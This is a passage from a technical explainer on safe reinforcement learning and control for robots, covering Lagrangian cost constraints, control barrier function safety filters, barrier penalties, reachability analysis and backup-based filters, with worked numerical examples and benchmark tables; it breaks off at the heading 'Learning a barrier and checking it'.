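Most of the evidence comes from a few simulated test suites. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which a robot moves around an arena to reach goals and incurs a cost when it touches a hazard. The robots range from a simple point to Doggo, a four-legged machine with 12 joints, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it to compare algorithms in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. According to Stooke and colleagues, the simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in that comparison. The result is more persuasive because Achiam was also the lead author of CPO. The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) also ranked Lagrangian methods as the safest overall, ahead of CPO-based methods, but the Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task on robot arms.

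Recent comparisons have produced less clear-cut results. Belouadah and colleagues trained 12 algorithms on nine tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. They used five runs of 10 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. The table gives the final return and cost on seven of these tasks. The plain and PID multipliers both adjust the penalty in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm.

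| Task | Plain multiplier: return, cost | PID multiplier: return, cost | CPO: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,190, 25.3 | 3,056, 19.6 |
| Humanoid | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,417, 26.4 | 6,213, 18.3 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 | 1,639, 28.1 |
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 22.6, 26.9 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 26.7, 27.4 |
| PointButton | 9.1, 24.1 | 1.4, 24.0 | 7.0, 25.0 |
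| CarButton | 0.5, 25.8 | −1.4, 32.7 | 0.9, 33.3 |

In the first three tasks a walking or hopping robot must respect a speed limit, and in the other four a robot must avoid hazards. CPO had a higher constraint cost than the plain multiplier on all four hazard tasks, which fits the 2019 result. On Ant and Humanoid it stayed well under the limit with only slightly less reward. The PID multiplier did well on the walking tasks but lost most of the reward on the hazard tasks. Tuning may explain this, since PID methods are sensitive to their three constants.

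These results are from the end of training, and the robots spent much of their training over the limit. On PointGoal, Belouadah and colleagues counted an average of 112 out of 500 rounds over the limit for the plain multiplier and 144 for the PID version. Their own method, CSPO, averaged 66. It adds a temporary extra penalty during a violation, scaled to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy.

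Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured the share of training that each method spent in violation. Their multiplier estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and it starts with a loose limit that it tightens gradually. With PPO on CarPush, a task in which a simulated car pushes an object, training violated the limit 68% of the time with the plain multiplier, 62% with the PID version and 42% with the new method. The average size of the violation fell from 21.5 with the plain multiplier to 12.4 with PID and 11.7 with the new method. This is a clear improvement, but a robot that breaks its limit for 42% of training is still not safe to train next to people.

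### Real robots and simulated training

All of these comparisons, including those with Doggo, took place in simulation. In 2023, Yunho Kim and colleagues at KAIST in South Korea trained walking controllers for several legged robots in simulation, then used them to make real robots walk. They stated many requirements as constraints instead of reward terms, which left only one reward coefficient to tune.

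Elliot Chane-Sane and colleagues at LAAS-CNRS introduced a simpler method in 2024, called *constraints as terminations*. Whenever the simulated robot breaks a constraint, there is some chance that it loses all its future rewards, as if the run had ended. Suppose the robot exceeds a torque limit when it can expect 40 more points, and the chance of termination is 25%. It then loses 10 points on average. Later in training, when it can expect 200 more points, it loses 50 for the same violation. The penalty therefore grows as the robot improves, without a multiplier. The method requires positive future rewards, because otherwise ending the run would raise the robot's score. It also has no setting for an allowed amount of violation, so it suits limits that the robot should always respect. The team trained a Solo quadruped this way, and the real robot crossed difficult obstacles.

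For robots like these, violations during training happen only in a simulator, where, as Ray and colleagues observe, safety concerns are minimal. An engineer can let the cost oscillate, save the policy at regular intervals and keep one that passes a separate test. The Lagrangian method needs no model of the robot beyond the simulator, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that adding it to a standard algorithm takes relatively few code changes. It is therefore often a sensible default for quantities such as energy use or average motor load, where an occasional excess does little harm.

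### What a limit on average cost allows

Many small violations can produce the same average cost as a few severe ones, so a limit on the average does not distinguish between them, as the earlier comparison of policies A and B showed. Suppose a robot incurs one point of cost for every step in contact with a hazard, and its limit is an average of 25 points per 1,000-step run. In 39 runs out of 40 it has no contact, but in the other it drives into a hazard at the start and stays there for all 1,000 steps. Its average over the 40 runs is 25 points, which meets the limit.

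The rare disaster may also be missing from a round of training data. In Belouadah and colleagues' experiments, each round had 20,000 steps, or 20 full runs. With this policy, a round has a 60% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the measured cost is zero and the multiplier falls. In the other rounds, the measured cost is at least 50 and the multiplier rises. The penalty therefore rises and falls by chance, even though the policy has not changed.

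The way the engineer measures cost can hide other failures. If the cost is one point per contact, a gentle touch counts as much as a full-speed collision. If the limit applies to discounted cost with γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps into the run counts for less than 1% of one at the start. Stooke and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the limit to undiscounted cost.

In *SteinGate*, Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted how many individual episodes stayed within a cost limit of 25. In the last fifth of training, CPO met the limit in 26% of episodes on PointGoal1 and 78% on PointCircle1, a task in which the robot moves in circles. Some violations are expected, because a policy that averages exactly 25 will exceed the limit in about half its episodes if its costs are spread evenly around the average. Their method compares the whole distribution of recent costs with a safe reference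 and stops optimizing for reward whenever the two differ too much. It kept about 99% of episodes within the limit on both tasks, but on PointGoal1 its average return in those episodes was 9.8, compared with 19.2 for CPO.

An engineer can also set a limit for each state instead of each run, using a neural network to supply each state's multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a network makes the oscillation worse and can wrongly penalise safe states near a hazard. Its proposed method reduces both problems, but the limit still acts only through training. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often use an external mechanism, such as a safety filter, for requirements that must hold at every step (for example, a maximum torque or a minimum distance from people).

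## Filtering actions with a control barrier function

A control barrier function (CBF) gives a safety filter the test it needs, one that uses only the robot's current state and the proposed action but keeps the robot safe for as long as it runs.

### From invariant sets to control barrier functions

The idea starts with a function h(x) of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. As Ames and colleagues recount, Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system never leaves such a set if and only if h is not falling at any point of the boundary (h' ≥ 0 wherever h = 0). In the 2000s, researchers who wanted to prove machines safe rediscovered much the same condition and named their functions *barrier certificates*.

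Both results assume the system's behaviour is fixed, but a robot's designer can choose its actions. Early versions of the condition for systems with actions required some action with h' ≥ 0 at every state in the safe set, not just on the boundary. This is safe but far too strict. If h is the distance to a wall, the robot may never move towards the wall, even from 100 m away. If the condition applies only on the boundary, the controller does nothing until the robot gets there and must then switch abruptly, which can make the motors chatter.

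Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, set out a condition between these two. It lets h fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary and more and more slowly as it gets close:

h' ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is a constant multiple of h. From here on, α also stands for that constant, which has units of "per second".

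For a robot with dynamics x' = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate of change h' depends on the action u. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the safe set, at least one available action satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The gradient ∇h lists how fast h changes with each number in the state, so the left side is h' written out in full. The definition requires only that a suitable action exists, so the filter must ensure that the robot takes one.

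### Why the condition keeps the robot safe

Suppose the robot always takes actions that satisfy h' + αh ≥ 0. Multiply both sides by e^(αt), which is always positive. The left side is then exactly the rate of change of e^(αt)h, so that product can never decrease. At time zero it equals h(0), and therefore

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

Let h be a barrier function that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set, and let the filter allow only actions that satisfy h' ≥ −α(h). If α(h) = γh for a constant γ > 0, then h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). When h(0) > 0, this lower bound shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays inside. This property is called forward invariance. If α is nonlinear, Nagumo's theorem gives the same conclusion, because α(0) = 0 turns the condition into h' ≥ 0 on the boundary.

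The theorem requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary and that the chosen action vary continuously with the state. It also assumes that the model is correct and that the motors can deliver the action, which may not be true of a real robot.

Ames and colleagues also give a converse for safe sets that are closed and bounded. If some controller can keep the robot inside such a set, then h satisfies the condition on that set for some choice of α. So if an engineer cannot find a valid h for a closed and bounded set, either no controller can keep the robot inside it or the engineer has not yet found the right α.

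The inequality also requires a robot that has been pushed out of the safe set to move back toward it. Suppose a drone must stay 0.3 m from obstacles, so h is its distance minus 0.3 m, and α is 1. If a gust pushes it to 0.2 m, h is −0.1 and the condition becomes h' ≥ 0.1, so the drone must back away at 0.1 m/s or faster. Engineers often put the boundary of the safe set a little short of the real obstacle, which gives the robot room to recover before a collision. *Safe Physical Interaction of All-Electric Heavy-Duty Robotic Manipulators via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) does this for the wall and ceiling around a large robot arm, and for the end stops of its actuators.

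### What α tunes

The effect of α is easiest to see on a robot whose speed the policy sets directly. Let d be the distance to a wall and let the action u be the speed towards it, so that d' = −u. With h = d, the condition −u ≥ −αd becomes

u ≤ αd

The speed limit is proportional to the remaining distance. The table shows the effect on a policy that always commands 1.5 m/s and starts 3 m from the wall.

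| α (per second) | Speed limit at 0.5 m | Distance at which the filter starts to act | Braking needed at that point | Time to get within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 m/s | 3.0 m | 0.75 m/s² | 8.2 s |
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 4.4 s |
| 2 | 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m | 3.0 m/s² | 2.9 s |
| 5 | 2.5 m/s | 0.3 m | 7.5 m/s² | 2.2 s |

In theory, every row is equally safe. With a small α, the robot slows down early and creeps, while with a large α, the filter leaves the policy's actions unchanged until late and the robot then brakes hard. Raising α from 0.5 to 1 saves almost four seconds, but raising it from 2 to 5 saves less than one.

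A real robot cannot change speed instantly, which limits how large α can be. The cart from the earlier sections brakes at no more than 2 m/s², so at 1.5 m/s it could not follow the limit for α = 2. Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, simulated a robot with momentum that tried to follow the filtered speed past two obstacles. It got through safely with α at 0.1 and 0.2 but not at 0.5 or 1. They proved that the scheme keeps the robot safe if its speed controller removes errors at a faster rate than α and the robot does not start too close to an obstacle with too large a speed error. They advise starting with α near zero and raising it gradually. No single value of α suits every robot. In a similar simulation with different settings, Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions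 and Artificial Potential Fields*, found that 0.5 and 1 were safe and 2 was not.

The function α can also be nonlinear. With α(h) = 8h³, the robot can approach the wall faster than under the linear function when it is more than 0.5 m away, but must approach more slowly when it is closer. The speed limit at 0.5 m is still 1 m/s, but at 1 m it is 8 m/s instead of 2, and at 0.1 m it is 0.008 m/s instead of 0.2.

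### Finding the nearest allowed action

The CBF condition usually leaves many actions to choose from. The filter picks the one closest to the nominal action k(x) that the policy proposed:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a *quadratic program* (QP), a problem of minimising a squared quantity under limits that are linear in the unknowns. The limit is linear here because the action enters the dynamics only through the term g(x)u. Computers solve small QPs very quickly, so a robot can solve a new one for every command.

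With a single constraint and no bound on the action, no solver is necessary. Let Ψ be the amount by which the nominal action satisfies the condition:

Ψ = ∇h · (f + g k) + α(h)

If Ψ is zero or positive, the action is already acceptable and the filter passes it on unchanged. If Ψ is negative, the filter applies

u = k − Ψ b / ‖b‖²

where b is ∇h · g, the direction in which a change of action raises h' fastest.

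Suppose the robot with α = 2 is 0.5 m from the wall and the policy proposes a speed of 1.5 m/s. Then h' would be −1.5 and αh is 1.0, so Ψ is −0.5. Each additional 1 m/s toward the wall lowers h' by 1, so b is −1. The formula gives 1.5 − (−0.5)(−1)/1 = 1.0 m/s, which equals the speed limit 2 × 0.5. The filter would have left a proposal of 0.8 m/s, or of any speed in reverse, unchanged. If the policy keeps proposing 1.5 m/s, the distance shrinks as 0.5e^(−2t). After one second the robot is 6.8 cm from the wall and moving at 0.14 m/s, and it keeps getting closer without touching the wall.

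This calculation does not depend on where the nominal action came from, so the filter works the same way for a half-trained neural network as for a reckless pilot. Singletary and colleagues put a filter of this kind on a quadrotor that detected obstacles with an onboard laser scanner, then had a human pilot try to fly it into them. The filter kept the drone from crashing.

#### Two dimensions

Now let the robot move on a floor, 0.5 m from the surface of a pillar, with α still at 2. The policy proposes 1.2 m/s towards the pillar and 0.9 m/s sideways, a total of 1.5 m/s. Only motion towards the pillar changes h, and the limit on it is again 1.0 m/s. The filter therefore reduces the speed towards the pillar to 1.0 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The robot's heading turns about 5 degrees away from the pillar, and its total speed drops to 1.35 m/s.

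At 0.1 m the robot can approach at no more than 0.2 m/s, so the same proposal makes it slide past almost sideways. This deflection only happens if the proposal includes some sideways motion. If the policy heads for the exact centre of the pillar, the robot creeps to a halt in front of it. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that filters can create such unwanted resting points and endless loops.

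The nearest action depends on how the engineer measures distance between actions. For a robot that steers like a car, an action combines a forward speed in metres per second with a turning rate in radians per second, so the engineer has to decide how to weigh one against the other. Molnar and colleagues did this with a weight in the quadratic program. Turning on the spot does not change the distance to an obstacle, so with plain distance as h the filter could only brake such a robot. They therefore subtracted from h a term that is largest when the robot faces the obstacle, which let the filter steer as well. On a Unitree A1 four-legged robot, the filter based on plain distance made the robot sidestep around obstacles, while the one with the heading term made it walk forwards and turn. Both kept the robot safe with α = 0.2.

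#### Several limits at once

Most robots have more than one limit, and correcting an action for one limit can make it break another. Suppose a wall ahead restricts the forward speed to 1.0 m/s, and an obstacle lies 5 cm away, behind the robot and to its left. The unit vector towards the obstacle has components of 0.6 backwards and 0.8 to the left, and with α = 2 the robot may approach it at up to 0.1 m/s. The policy proposes 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.9 m/s to the left. This breaks only the wall's limit, because the forward motion carries the robot away from the obstacle. If the filter only reduces the forward speed to 1.0 m/s, the robot approaches the obstacle at 0.12 m/s, which exceeds the 0.1 m/s limit. Enforcing both limits together gives the correct action of 1.0 m/s forwards and 0.875 m/s to the left.

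*Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (Goel, 2026) studies shortcuts that correct a proposed action only for the limits it violates. It confirms that these shortcuts do not always give the nearest safe action, and proposes a check that the robot can run to tell when they do.

Engineers like such shortcuts because running a solver is sometimes impractical. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. In an aircraft, the solver would need certification for every flight condition, and it might not finish in time. In reinforcement learning, thousands of simulated robots may train in parallel, and solving a quadratic program for each one at every step is too slow. The paper's own formula covers any number of limits, but it requires knowing which of them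 are binding at the solution. Ten limits have 1,024 possible combinations, so the method calls a solver when the combination changes and uses the formula in between.

*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) describes a filter that keeps three joints within their range of motion by adjusting their commanded velocities. Each limit involves only one joint, so the limits do not interact and the quadratic program splits into separate one-line calculations. With α = 5, a rotating joint that is 0.1 radians from its end stop may move towards it at no more than 0.5 radians per second. The filter needs little enough computation to run inside the motor communication software, at the full rate of the motor control loop.

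### A penalty at the same spot

If the same robot, 0.5 m from the wall, has a policy trained with a crash penalty and no filter, the policy's speed command goes straight to the motors. Nothing corrects the command if the policy makes a mistake because this state is unlike those it met in training.

The two approaches also need different information. A penalty requires a way to detect crashes during training and enough crashes to learn from, but no equations. The filter needs no crashes, reward or training, but it does require a measurement of the distance at every step, a formula for how commands change that distance, and an h that meets the definition. The filter also protects only what h describes. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) points out that a filter on a robot's hand doesn't stop the wrist and forearm from hitting things.

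The difference is clearest when the task reward changes. Suppose that at this spot driving at 1.5 m/s earns the robot 0.5 points more than driving at 1.0 m/s, but leads to a crash in 2% of runs. If a crash carries a penalty of 30 points, the expected loss is 0.6 points, which outweighs the gain, so the slower speed is better. Now suppose the engineer doubles the reward for going forward, perhaps because the robot was too slow. The faster speed then earns an extra 1.0 point for the same expected loss, and a well-trained policy will choose it. The threshold formula of Massiani and colleagues shows the same effect. Doubling every reward doubles the penalty that guarantees safety, from 68 to 136 in the example with failure within 50 steps and γ = 0.99, so a penalty of 100 is no longer guaranteed to be enough.

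With the filter, the robot drives at 1.0 m/s in both cases, because the reward does not appear in u ≤ αd. However, a policy rewarded more for speed will command speeds above the limit more often, so the robot will spend more time at the limit, where an error in the model or the sensors does the most harm.

The size of a penalty can matter even when the robot also has a filter. In *FAITH* (2026), a method that uses a penalty while learning a safety filter, cutting the maximum penalty to a quarter of its original value made the robot less safe. Doubling it left the safety rate unchanged and slightly reduced the return.

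A filter also makes it easier to add a hazard later. If someone puts a hot pan on the table, a filter can immediately add a constraint based on the pan's position, while a policy that learned avoidance in training may need retraining. However, learned avoidance needs no extra computation when the robot runs, and it can better account for what happens later. A policy trained with penalties can learn to go round the wall and through the door. The filter compares actions only for the present instant, so it slows the robot in front of the wall without planning a route through the door.

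### Barrier terms that are penalties

A second line of work on safe learning uses the word "barrier" in a different sense. Ames and colleagues explain that barrier certificates took their name from optimisation, where a barrier function is added to the objective and grows without limit as the solution approaches a forbidden region. This function is usually logarithmic. *A Logarithmic Barrier Method For Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) also calls the technique the *interior penalty method*, which describes it better.

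Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, apply it to robot learning. If J_C is the policy's expected cost and d its budget, their algorithm adds to the training objective the term

log(d − J_C) / t

With a budget of 25 and t = 20, the term is zero at a cost of 24, −0.12 at 24.9 and −0.23 at 24.99, and it goes to minus infinity as the cost approaches 25. It has little effect far from the limit, and a larger t makes the drop near the limit more abrupt. Liu and colleagues prove that training with the term lowers the best achievable objective by at most 1/t for each constraint, or 0.05 here, as long as the best policy stays strictly within its budget. In their experiments, a larger t could bring higher reward, but also higher cost and slower learning.

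This method trains against a budget, and it did better than CPO and a Lagrangian method in the reported tests. But like the other methods that limit average cost, it acts only during training and does not check individual actions. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) also uses the logarithm as a penalty, but to solve the underlying decision problem.

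Robots have also long used penalty-like terms while they move. In an *artificial potential field*, the goal pulls the robot and each obstacle pushes it away, with a push that grows without limit near the obstacle's surface. The robot's velocity is the sum of the pull and the push. In a standard version with all constants set to 1, a wall 0.8 m away pushes the robot back at 0.39 m/s. If the goal pulls the robot toward the wall at only 0.2 m/s, the robot moves backwards, although a control barrier function with α = 2 would let it approach at up to 1.6 m/s. If the goal pulls at a constant 1.5 m/s, the robot comes to rest 0.63 m from the wall. If the pull doubles, it rests at 0.54 m, because the method, like a reward penalty, trades progress on the task against distance from the obstacle.

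Singletary and colleagues proved that any such potential field can be turned into a control barrier function, using the pull as the nominal action and deriving h from the push. They also compared the two methods on a real quadrotor. The potential field oscillated more than it had in simulation and failed to get the drone through a doorway 0.7 m wide. The filter got it through with α left at 1 and no tuning. Ames, a member of the team, helped develop control barrier functions, but the team tuned the potential field beforehand, which makes the comparison fairer.

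The two meanings of "barrier" have a common origin. Ames, Xu and colleagues began with a logarithmic function, B = −log(h/(1 + h)), which also goes to infinity at the boundary. They constrained the action by limiting how fast B may grow, rather than adding B to an objective. Later work mostly uses h itself, because infinite values are awkward for an onboard computer and B has no meaning once the robot is outside the safe set. A barrier function is a penalty if it appears in a paper's objective, where more reward can push the solution closer to the limit, and a control barrier function if it appears in an inequality that every action must satisfy.

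### A filter on a learned humanoid policy

Policies for arms and legged robots usually output target joint positions rather than speeds, and a simple controller turns these targets into motor torques. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues built a filter for such policies in *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026). Their quadratic program, Acc-CBF-QP, solves for the joint accelerations that best reproduce the policy's torques while respecting limits on joint position, joint velocity and torque, and keeping the robot from colliding with itself.

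Working with accelerations puts all these limits into one problem. The velocity limit has the same form as the wall example, with velocity in place of position and acceleration in place of velocity. A joint's acceleration may be at most λ times the difference between its maximum and current velocities. With λ = 20 per second, a joint 0.5 rad/s below its maximum velocity may accelerate at up to 10 rad/s². Acceleration changes position only later, through velocity, so the position limit needs a longer inequality that includes both velocity and acceleration.

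The team first tried the filter on a Kinova Gen3 arm with seven joints, using a publicly available policy trained without safety limits. When the arm moved back and forth between two targets, the filter did not measurably change its path. They then started the arm from a pose that was not part of the policy's training. Without the filter, a joint exceeded its limit and the arm shut itself down. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit and the arm kept running.

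The harder test used a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. Its walking policy had already been trained with constraints as terminations, so the experiment measures what a filter adds to a policy that stays within most of its limits. The table gives violations per second on the real robot for the version of the filter whose torques stay closest to the policy's.

| Limit | Policy alone | With the filter |
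|---|---|---|
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 |

Total violations fell by 92%, but almost all of the improvement was in torque, and capping each motor's torque would have removed those violations too. Violations of the velocity limit, which depends on predicting how the body will move, fell by only about a quarter. A second version of the filter, which tries to match the policy's accelerations instead of its torques, had 1.32 velocity violations per second, more than the policy alone. In simulation, both versions had none. The difference between simulation and the real robot is consistent with the team's analysis, which guarantees only that the robot stays near the safe set when the model is imperfect. The manufacturer's model of the H1 was off by more than 8 kg, and the team could only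 partly correct it.

The simulated tests are better evidence that the filter improves on a simple torque cap. Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the robot to walk fast, using a policy with smaller safety margins, and ended each run at a fall or a serious violation. Without the filter, the robot exceeded a joint limit in 84% of runs and collided with itself in the other 16%, and capping the torque did not change this. With the filter there were no violations, and the median run lasted 3.1 seconds instead of 2.6. Every filtered run still ended in a fall, because none of the constraints required the robot to stay upright.

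The whole calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor, well within the 2.5 milliseconds available for each command. Uneven ground was a bigger problem, because the limits sometimes conflicted there and no acceleration satisfied them all. This happened at a rate of about 5% with the torque-matching version and 11% with the other. The filter then fell back on damping the joints or capping the policy's own torques, and the robot had no safety guarantee during that time.

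## Finding a safe set that the motors can keep

Distance to the wall was a valid barrier function in the previous section's examples because the policy set the robot's speed directly. Most motors supply a force or torque instead, so the policy controls acceleration. For the cart, h = d then gives h' = −v, which does not contain the action u. The condition h' ≥ −αh becomes v ≤ αd, and the filter cannot enforce it by adjusting u because u does not affect the cart's current speed or distance.

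A function's *relative degree* is the number of times you have to differentiate it before the action appears. For the cart, speed has relative degree one and distance has relative degree two. Breeden and Panagou (2021) point out in *High Relative Degree Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* that if any action satisfies the barrier condition for a function of relative degree two, every action does, so the condition can't be used to choose between actions.

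A filter that tests the distance reacts too late. Suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, with α = 2. The cart passes the test because 2 ≤ 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, so the policy may accelerate at the full 2 m/s². The test first fails about 0.07 seconds later. By then the cart is 1.07 m from the wall at 2.13 m/s and needs 1.13 m to stop.

### Building the brakes into the barrier

The cart needs a barrier function that accounts for its stopping distance. If a is the hardest braking it can manage, a suitable choice while it moves towards the wall is

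h = d − v²/(2a)

This is the distance that would be left if the cart braked fully from now until it stopped. Its rate of change is h' = −v(1 + u/a), which does contain the action, and the barrier condition becomes

u ≤ −a(1 − αh/v)

With a = 2 m/s², d = 1.2 m and v = 2 m/s, h is 0.2 m. For α = 2 the condition is u ≤ −2(1 − 0.2), so the cart must brake at 1.6 m/s² or harder. At the same speed but 2 m from the wall, it may coast but not accelerate, and at 3 m it may use any acceleration the motors can produce. When h = 0, the condition requires exactly full braking. No state in the safe set requires harder braking than that, so the filter's quadratic program always has a solution.

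Breeden and Panagou prove that the same formula works for other robots if a is a deceleration that the robot can achieve everywhere in the safe set. When the robot is moving away from the obstacle, they use the plain distance instead. If the achievable deceleration varies from place to place, the formula keeps the robot farther from the obstacle than necessary wherever it can brake harder. For example, a cart that can brake at only 1 m/s² on a ramp has to use that value on flat ground too.

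They also give a more general recipe, in which the engineer picks an evasive manoeuvre and defines h as the smallest safety margin the robot would have if it carried out that manoeuvre from its current state. For the cart, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the smallest margin is the distance remaining when it stops.

### High-order barrier functions

Another approach keeps the distance as the starting point and applies the barrier condition repeatedly until the action appears. Xiao and Belta (2019) introduced these *high-order control barrier functions* in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, generalising an earlier version. In the notation of Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, the cart has

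ψ₀ = d

ψ₁ = ψ₀' + α₁ψ₀ = α₁d − v

The filter then requires ψ₁' ≥ −α₂ψ₁, which works out as

u ≤ α₁α₂d − (α₁ + α₂)v

If ψ₀ and ψ₁ both start non-negative, they stay that way. The inequality on u keeps ψ₁ from going negative, so v never exceeds α₁d, the speed limit from the previous section.

The argument works only if the cart can brake as hard as the inequality requires. For the cart at 1.2 m and 2 m/s, with α₁ = α₂ = 2, the upper limit on u is 4.8 − 8 = −3.2, so the cart would have to brake at 3.2 m/s² or more. Its maximum is 2 m/s², although braking that hard would still stop it with 0.2 m to spare.

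Smaller constants remove the conflict. If the cart's top speed is 4 m/s, α₁ = 0.5 is small enough, because the inequality then never requires more than 0.5 × 4 = 2 m/s² of braking. But the safe set then contains only states with v ≤ 0.5d, so at 2 m/s the cart must stay at least 4 m from the wall, four times its stopping distance. Xiao and Belta also resolve conflicts with the motor limits by scaling these functions down, and demonstrate this on adaptive cruise control. Breeden and Panagou comment that finding functions that work may not be straightforward.

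A high-order barrier function also needs the action to appear at the same derivative in every state. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example where this is impossible. The system moves like the cart, and its position has to stay between two limits. A smooth function that is positive between the limits and zero at both has a peak between them. At the peak, the function's slope with respect to position is zero, so the action disappears from the second time derivative. Giving each limit its own function avoids the peak, but then the filter has to satisfy two inequalities at once.

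The method's main attraction is that it needs little computation and no search for a safe set. An engineer who uses it still has to check that the motors can do what the filter requires at every state in the set.

### Computing the largest safe set

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* finds the viability kernel itself. It uses the constraint function c(x), which for the cart is the distance to the wall, as a safety margin. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will have from x onwards if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. The robot can stay safe from every state where V(x) is zero or more. For the cart, the best action is to brake fully, so V = d − v²/4, the same function as before.

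For most robots, nobody can write down a formula for V, so a computer calculates it on a grid of states. The computer starts with V = c at every grid point and steps backwards in time, lowering the value at a point if even the best action there leads to a lower value a moment later. States from which a crash is unavoidable end up with negative values. The calculation can also include a disturbance, such as wind, that always pushes in the worst direction.

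This can produce a much larger set than a simpler method does. For the pendulum from the first section, Wabersich and colleagues derived an elliptical safe set from a standard linear controller. By their numbers, the ellipse covers about 17% of the combinations of angle and speed that the limits allow, while roughly half of all allowed combinations are viable. They then used a grid to compute the full set.

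The drawback is that the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The table uses 31 points per variable and four bytes per point.

| State variables | Example | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The cart | 961 | 4 kB |
| 4 | Position and velocity on a floor | 924,000 | 3.7 MB |
| 6 | Position and velocity in the air | 888 million | 3.6 GB |
| 10 | A quadrotor, with orientation | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.3 million GB |

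*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) puts the practical limit at typically fewer than six variables. Below that limit, faster hardware now allows a calculation that used to take minutes or hours to run while the robot is moving, as Weekly and Bayen (2026) show in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*. On a workstation graphics card, their solver took 9 milliseconds for a standard pursuit problem with three variables and 16 milliseconds for one with four. At that speed, a robot can update its safe set when the wind or the obstacles change. However, the four-variable grid had only 31 points per variable, which would put them 20 cm apart across a room 6 m wide.

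### Simulating an escape

A robot can avoid the grid by checking only its current state. It needs a *backup policy*, such as braking to a standstill, and a small *base set* in which that policy is known to keep it safe forever. The robot simulates the backup policy from its current state. If the simulated robot reaches the base set within a fixed time without failing on the way, the current state is safe.

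The robot can always stay inside the set of states that pass this test. If the escape works from one state, it also works from every later state along its path, and a robot that reaches the base set can remain there. For the cart, with full braking as the backup policy and standing still in front of the wall as the base set, the test again gives d ≥ v²/4. Simulating only half a second would limit the set to speeds up to 1 m/s, because the cart takes longer to stop from higher speeds. A backup policy that braked at 1 m/s² would give d ≥ v²/2. A short simulation or weak braking therefore makes the set smaller but does not make the robot unsafe.

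Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters that use this idea. A *backup control barrier function* uses the smallest margin along the simulated escape as h, and the filter picks the action closest to the policy's that keeps this margin from falling too fast. The current action affects every later state in the simulation, so it appears in the inequality even when the original limit has relative degree two or more. The backup policy's action always satisfies the inequality, so the filter always has a solution.

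*Model predictive shielding* either accepts the policy's action or replaces it with the backup policy's. It accepts the action if simulating it for one time step, followed by the backup policy, ends safely. Suppose the cart is again 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the shield checks its action ten times a second. Coasting for one step would use up the whole 0.2 m margin, but the cart could still stop just in time, so the shield allows it. Accelerating would leave the cart 0.99 m from the wall and needing 1.21 m to stop, so the shield brakes fully instead.

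*Gatekeeper* tries many switching times instead of one. It accepts the policy's action if the robot can follow the policy for some length of time and then escape safely. This helps when an escape is impossible now but will be possible shortly, for example when a robot is halfway past an obstacle. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a corridor with a faster obstacle that filled the corridor's width. The robot could avoid the obstacle only by entering a pocket in the side wall. It followed its own controller on 29% of steps with the backup barrier function, 55% with shielding and 88% with gatekeeper, and it reached the goal only with gatekeeper.

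Panagou, one of the team, also helped develop gatekeeper. However, a proof supports part of the result by showing that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where shielding does. Gatekeeper's advantage depends on good predictions, which in the corridor had to cover the obstacle's position for up to 22 seconds ahead.

### Learning a barrier and checking it

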